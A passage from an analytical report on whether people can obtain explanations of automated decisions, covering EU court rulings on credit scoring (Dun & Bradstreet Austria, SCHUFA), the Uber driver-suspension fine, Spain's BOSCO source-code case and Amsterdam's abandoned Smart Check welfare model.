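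The two courts faced similar secrecy, but it disadvantaged the defendant in Wisconsin and the state in The Hague. Loomis had to show that the secret calculation had wronged him, which he could not do without seeing it. The Hague court instead required the state to justify its interference with people's private lives, and the state could not do that while keeping the model secret.

The ruling protected residents although nobody had told them how SyRI worked, which counts against the claim that the people affected must be informed before anything can improve. Residents still could not learn from the judgment which indicators the model used or whether it had flagged them. The ruling also stopped only one system, not the practice of combining records. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a broader law on data sharing between agencies, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

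The state could have addressed its concern that people would game the model by showing it to the judges in confidence. Five years later, the European Union's highest court required companies to disclose their trade secrets in a similar way.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment had found that she was not creditworthy. The assessment came from the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment to her. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her any more than it already had.

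The agency had told CK very little. According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, it sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

An Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, then refused to do so on the ground that the agency had already done enough, although it had sent CK nothing new since the ruling. She sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that the agency should disclose at least:

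- the personal data it had used about CK;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert added that, to check these, CK would need a list of the scores the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then see whether the formula reproduced other people's scores, but the list would also contain their data. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this information the GDPR required the agency to disclose.

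### Who makes the decision when an agency supplies the score

The Court of Justice first had to settle another credit case. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Credit agencies could argue that they only supplied a number and the bank or phone company made the decision. The bank could truthfully say it did not know how the agency had calculated the number, so the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation.

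In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA which information it had used to score her and how it had weighed it. SCHUFA told her the score and, in broad terms, how it calculated scores, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Agencies whose scores are used this way therefore owe explanations directly to the people they score.

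### What the Court of Justice required

Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, because it explicitly mentions one only in its preamble. In CK's case the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people this right when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, however complicated the system is.

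The court also held that a company does not meet this duty by sending the person a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. In Burrell's terms, it treated lack of skill as a separate problem from secrecy. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can be accurate and still leave CK unable to show that the refusal was wrong, as Freiesleben and colleagues proved. But the court also required the agency to explain any difference between the score it had sent her and the one that led to the refusal.

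The short, plain explanation the ruling calls for is easier for CK to understand than a formula, but harder for her to check. The Vienna court had worried about this, since a right to information is of little use if a company can send false information without anyone noticing.

The Court of Justice partly addressed this by ruling that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austria had a law that, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow a country to decide the outcome in advance like this.

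Confidential review lets a reviewer compare the company's account with its records, which CK could not do from a letter. But the reviewer needs the skills to do so. The Vienna court needed an outside expert even to work out what to ask for, and a small regulator may have nobody who can tell whether a formula matches an explanation.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute, so the case went back to Vienna, more than five years after the Austrian ruling that CK was owed an explanation. Even a perfect explanation would not oblige the phone company to offer her a contract. According to the judgment, the main purpose of an explanation is to let people use their other rights under Article 22, to state their view and contest the decision. Courts have continued to apply these rules to credit agencies. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to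 explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

### European rights in December 2026

Several EU laws now give people some right to information about automated decisions, and they differ in which decisions they cover.

| Provision | Decisions covered | What a person can demand | Position in December 2026 |
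|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | For the logic of a decision, at least those that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects | A copy of their data, and meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences | In application since 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same fully automated decisions | Not to be subject to them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and legal authorisation; under the first two, human intervention and a chance to contest | In application since 2018 |
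| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Human intervention, an explanation, a chance to give their view, and a review | National rules due to apply since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, if they significantly affect someone who considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Uncertain |

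The uncertainty over the AI Act comes from a recent amending law, which delayed the rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). However, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the delay applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading people have had this right since August. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system yet meets the condition that triggers Article 86. Relying on the right is risky until a court or the European Commission settles the point.

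This matters more for job applicants than for borrowers, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski therefore regards the Consumer Credit Directive as the main source of the right to an explanation in lending. The directive covers more cases than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because an assessment need only "involve" automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each result.

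The directive binds lenders only through national law. EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) gives 20 November 2025 as the deadline for EU countries to adopt national rules and 20 November 2026 as the date from which they must apply them. If a country is late, an applicant normally cannot enforce the directive against a private lender. The rights were only a few weeks old in December 2026, so there was no evidence yet of whether borrowers use them.

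Another part of the directive might help Alice more if she lived in the EU. Lenders must assess people using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and the European Parliament notes in its summary that social networks do not count as an external source. A lender would find it very hard to defend using her voting record or the websites she visits. This rule would protect her even if she never asked for an explanation, because it limits what information the lender may use.

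### Whether technical explanations serve these rights

Górski doubts that borrowers will gain much if lenders satisfy these laws with the output of explanation software. An applicant might learn that his age of 55 contributed 40% towards his rejection, or that he would have been approved at 50. Górski argues that such information was developed for engineers, who use it to find bugs and improve models, and that it does not give a borrower an argument against the decision. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender complies with the law on paper but the borrower is no better off.

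Figures about the model as a whole can be even less useful. Górski reports that a Dutch appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the weights that apply across all cases. These weights give only what Kim and Routledge call a generic explanation, which can miss the reason a particular application was rejected.

He supports the argument with research, some of it his own, in which lawyers saw the output of LIME and similar methods. Legal professionals are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, but they received text with the most influential parts marked and were unsure what to make of it. Tax lawyers likewise found technical explanations unlike anything they normally work with. These participants were not people who had been refused loans, but most borrowers seem unlikely to find the same material easier.

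Górski wants lenders to provide a justification instead, which would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules and explain how the decision follows from them. He compares a lender that uses a credit score to a judge who hears an expert witness. The judge may follow the expert, but cannot just write in the judgment that the expert has decided.

Suppose a lender refuses any loan that would bring an applicant's total repayments above 35% of their income. An applicant earns €2,000 a month, already repays €500, and would repay another €300 on the new loan. That makes €800, or 40% of her income, so the lender refuses. She can check every figure. If the €500 includes a loan she paid off last year, she can say so and the decision should change.

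But like the bank's letter to Sam, this one could be reasonable and still hide the real reason for the refusal. Górski, like Muralidharan and Savulescu, separates how a decision-maker reaches a decision from how he justifies it. The Court of Justice's ruling limits how far a lender can use this distinction, because an explanation must describe the procedure and principles *actually applied*. Even a convincing justification would not satisfy the GDPR if it ignored them. The ruling already prohibits the worst practice Górski describes, which is sending people a formula and leaving them to work it out.

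The best letter would therefore truthfully explain what decided the case and argue that this was a good reason. Górski suggests that language models could draft the argument, with fixed rules to guard against invented facts. He has not yet tested whether borrowers who receive such letters challenge refusals more successfully.

### The fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for how it suspended drivers between 2018 and 2022. Software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts if it flagged possible fraud or if their customer ratings were too low, and it permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The case began when a human rights group took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator.

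Press reports have described the Dutch data protection authority's fine against Uber as a penalty for both automation and poor disclosure, which is formally correct. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22, on automated decisions, and Article 13, on informing people about them. PPC Land points out that the regulator has not published how much of the fine was for each.

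The available evidence suggests the lack of human involvement mattered more. The authority's deputy chair said a human should have looked at the decisions first. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, likewise emphasises the complete absence of human intervention. It also mentions that the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers. The new fine was more than 80 times as large, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two cases covered different conduct.

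Even if Uber had told drivers exactly how the software worked, the suspensions would still have been unlawful, because drivers would have lost their income without anyone considering their case. Human review, which people often request together with disclosure, could have prevented the breach of Article 22, but Uber would still have broken Article 13 if drivers had remained poorly informed.

Human review works only if the reviewer is willing and able to disagree with the software. Górski recalls the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials accepted the results of opaque risk assessments because "computer said so". The Dutch regulator's draft guidance on human intervention, published in 2025, would require that reviewers have real authority to overrule a system and do so when necessary.

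Uber disputes the decision and has appealed. It told Sterling that its policies include human reviews (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). *Uber fined nearly 1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the authority had examined policies Uber abandoned years ago. The regulator agrees that the practice has stopped. Even if the courts uphold the fine, it will not compensate drivers for lost earnings.

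The legal basis for such cases may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The new wording would let a company fully automate a decision even if a person could have made it. This was still a proposal in August 2026, according to PPC Land, which notes that Uber's conduct would have been analyzed differently under it.

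### The source code of a Spanish benefits program

A dispute over secrecy in Spain led to the widest disclosure that any of these courts ordered. Power companies use the government's BOSCO program to check whether households qualify for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable people. After people who appeared to qualify were refused, the transparency organisation Civio asked the government in 2018 for the program's technical documents and source code.

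Spain's transparency council ordered the release of the technical specification and test results for the BOSCO program, but not its code. In 2019, Civio reported that BOSCO was wrongly rejecting some eligible applicants, including certain widowed pensioners and large families. Civio kept asking for the code to check whether the program followed the law. Two lower courts refused, accepting that release could infringe the government's intellectual property and make the program vulnerable to attack.

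The Spanish Supreme Court overturned these rulings in September 2025 and recognised Civio's right to the source code. It treated access to public information as a constitutional right that becomes more important when public bodies use software to decide who receives benefits. The court considered intellectual property a weak reason for secrecy because the government had no commercial interest in the program. It also doubted that security required secrecy, since outside scrutiny can help find vulnerabilities.

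Source code is more informative for BOSCO than it would be for Alice's lender, because BOSCO applies eligibility rules that the government has already published and does not learn its rules from data. A programmer can compare the code with the law line by line and find out whether the program refuses people whom the law entitles to help. There may be no such text to compare with a trained model.

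Civio was also the right recipient for the code, because it can read it on behalf of people who struggle to pay an electricity bill, few of whom could read it themselves. One error in the code may affect thousands of households. Even so, the ruling came seven years after the request and did not itself grant anyone a discount. A household wrongly denied the discount because of an error in BOSCO would still need the government to correct the program and reopen its case.

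### Amsterdam's open experiment

Amsterdam tried to avoid such disputes by being open from the start about Smart Check, software meant to help its staff decide which welfare applications to investigate for fraud or mistakes. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project and published their findings in June 2025.

The city took most of the precautions that experts recommend. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. It left out nationality, sex and age and tried to avoid obvious proxies for them. It paid outside consultants to look for bias, consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, and gave the journalists access to the model and its test results. Secrecy was therefore not the problem, and the model was simple enough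 to reduce the mismatch between its workings and human reasoning.

Early tests nevertheless showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The developers adjusted the weight of past cases in the training data, and the difference shrank. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications, and this time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned it later that year, after spending about half a million euros.

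Disclosure did not make Smart Check fair. Anyone with access could see which characteristics it used, but nobody could tell from them which groups it would wrongly flag in practice. The city learned which groups these were by counting mistakes on real applications. It could have run the same test in private, so the test did more than openness to reveal the bias. Publicity may still have influenced what happened next, because launching a biased system after publicly promising a fair one would be embarrassing for the city.

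The welfare recipients' council opposed the project because its members did not want the city to treat people who ask for help as potential fraudsters. Neither tests of the model nor more information about it could resolve this objection, because the members objected to the model's purpose.

Abandoning Smart Check protected applicants from a system that did not work well, but the city still had to choose whom to investigate. It continued to rely on caseworkers for this. Their reasons may be harder to examine than the model's 15 characteristics, and dropping the model did not show that their choices were fair.

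### What case reports can establish

A single case can prove that something is possible. Amsterdam's pilot refutes the claim that an inspectable model, outside review and public consultation always produce a fair system. Cases can also show how a remedy fails in practice. No one would have predicted from an experiment on explanations that CK could win in court and then have to sue the city that was supposed to enforce the ruling.

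Case reports are a poor guide to how often these problems occur. Most people would not spend years fighting over a €10 phone contract, and most of those BOSCO refused had no organisation like Civio to take up their case. A survey by the Dutch regulator, published in 2026, found that nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. Quietly settled disputes and unnoticed errors also seldom reach a published judgment.

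A single case also cannot show what would have happened otherwise. Amsterdam might have dropped a secret system just as quickly if it had tested that system as carefully. The judge who sentenced Loomis said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, but nobody could check that either.
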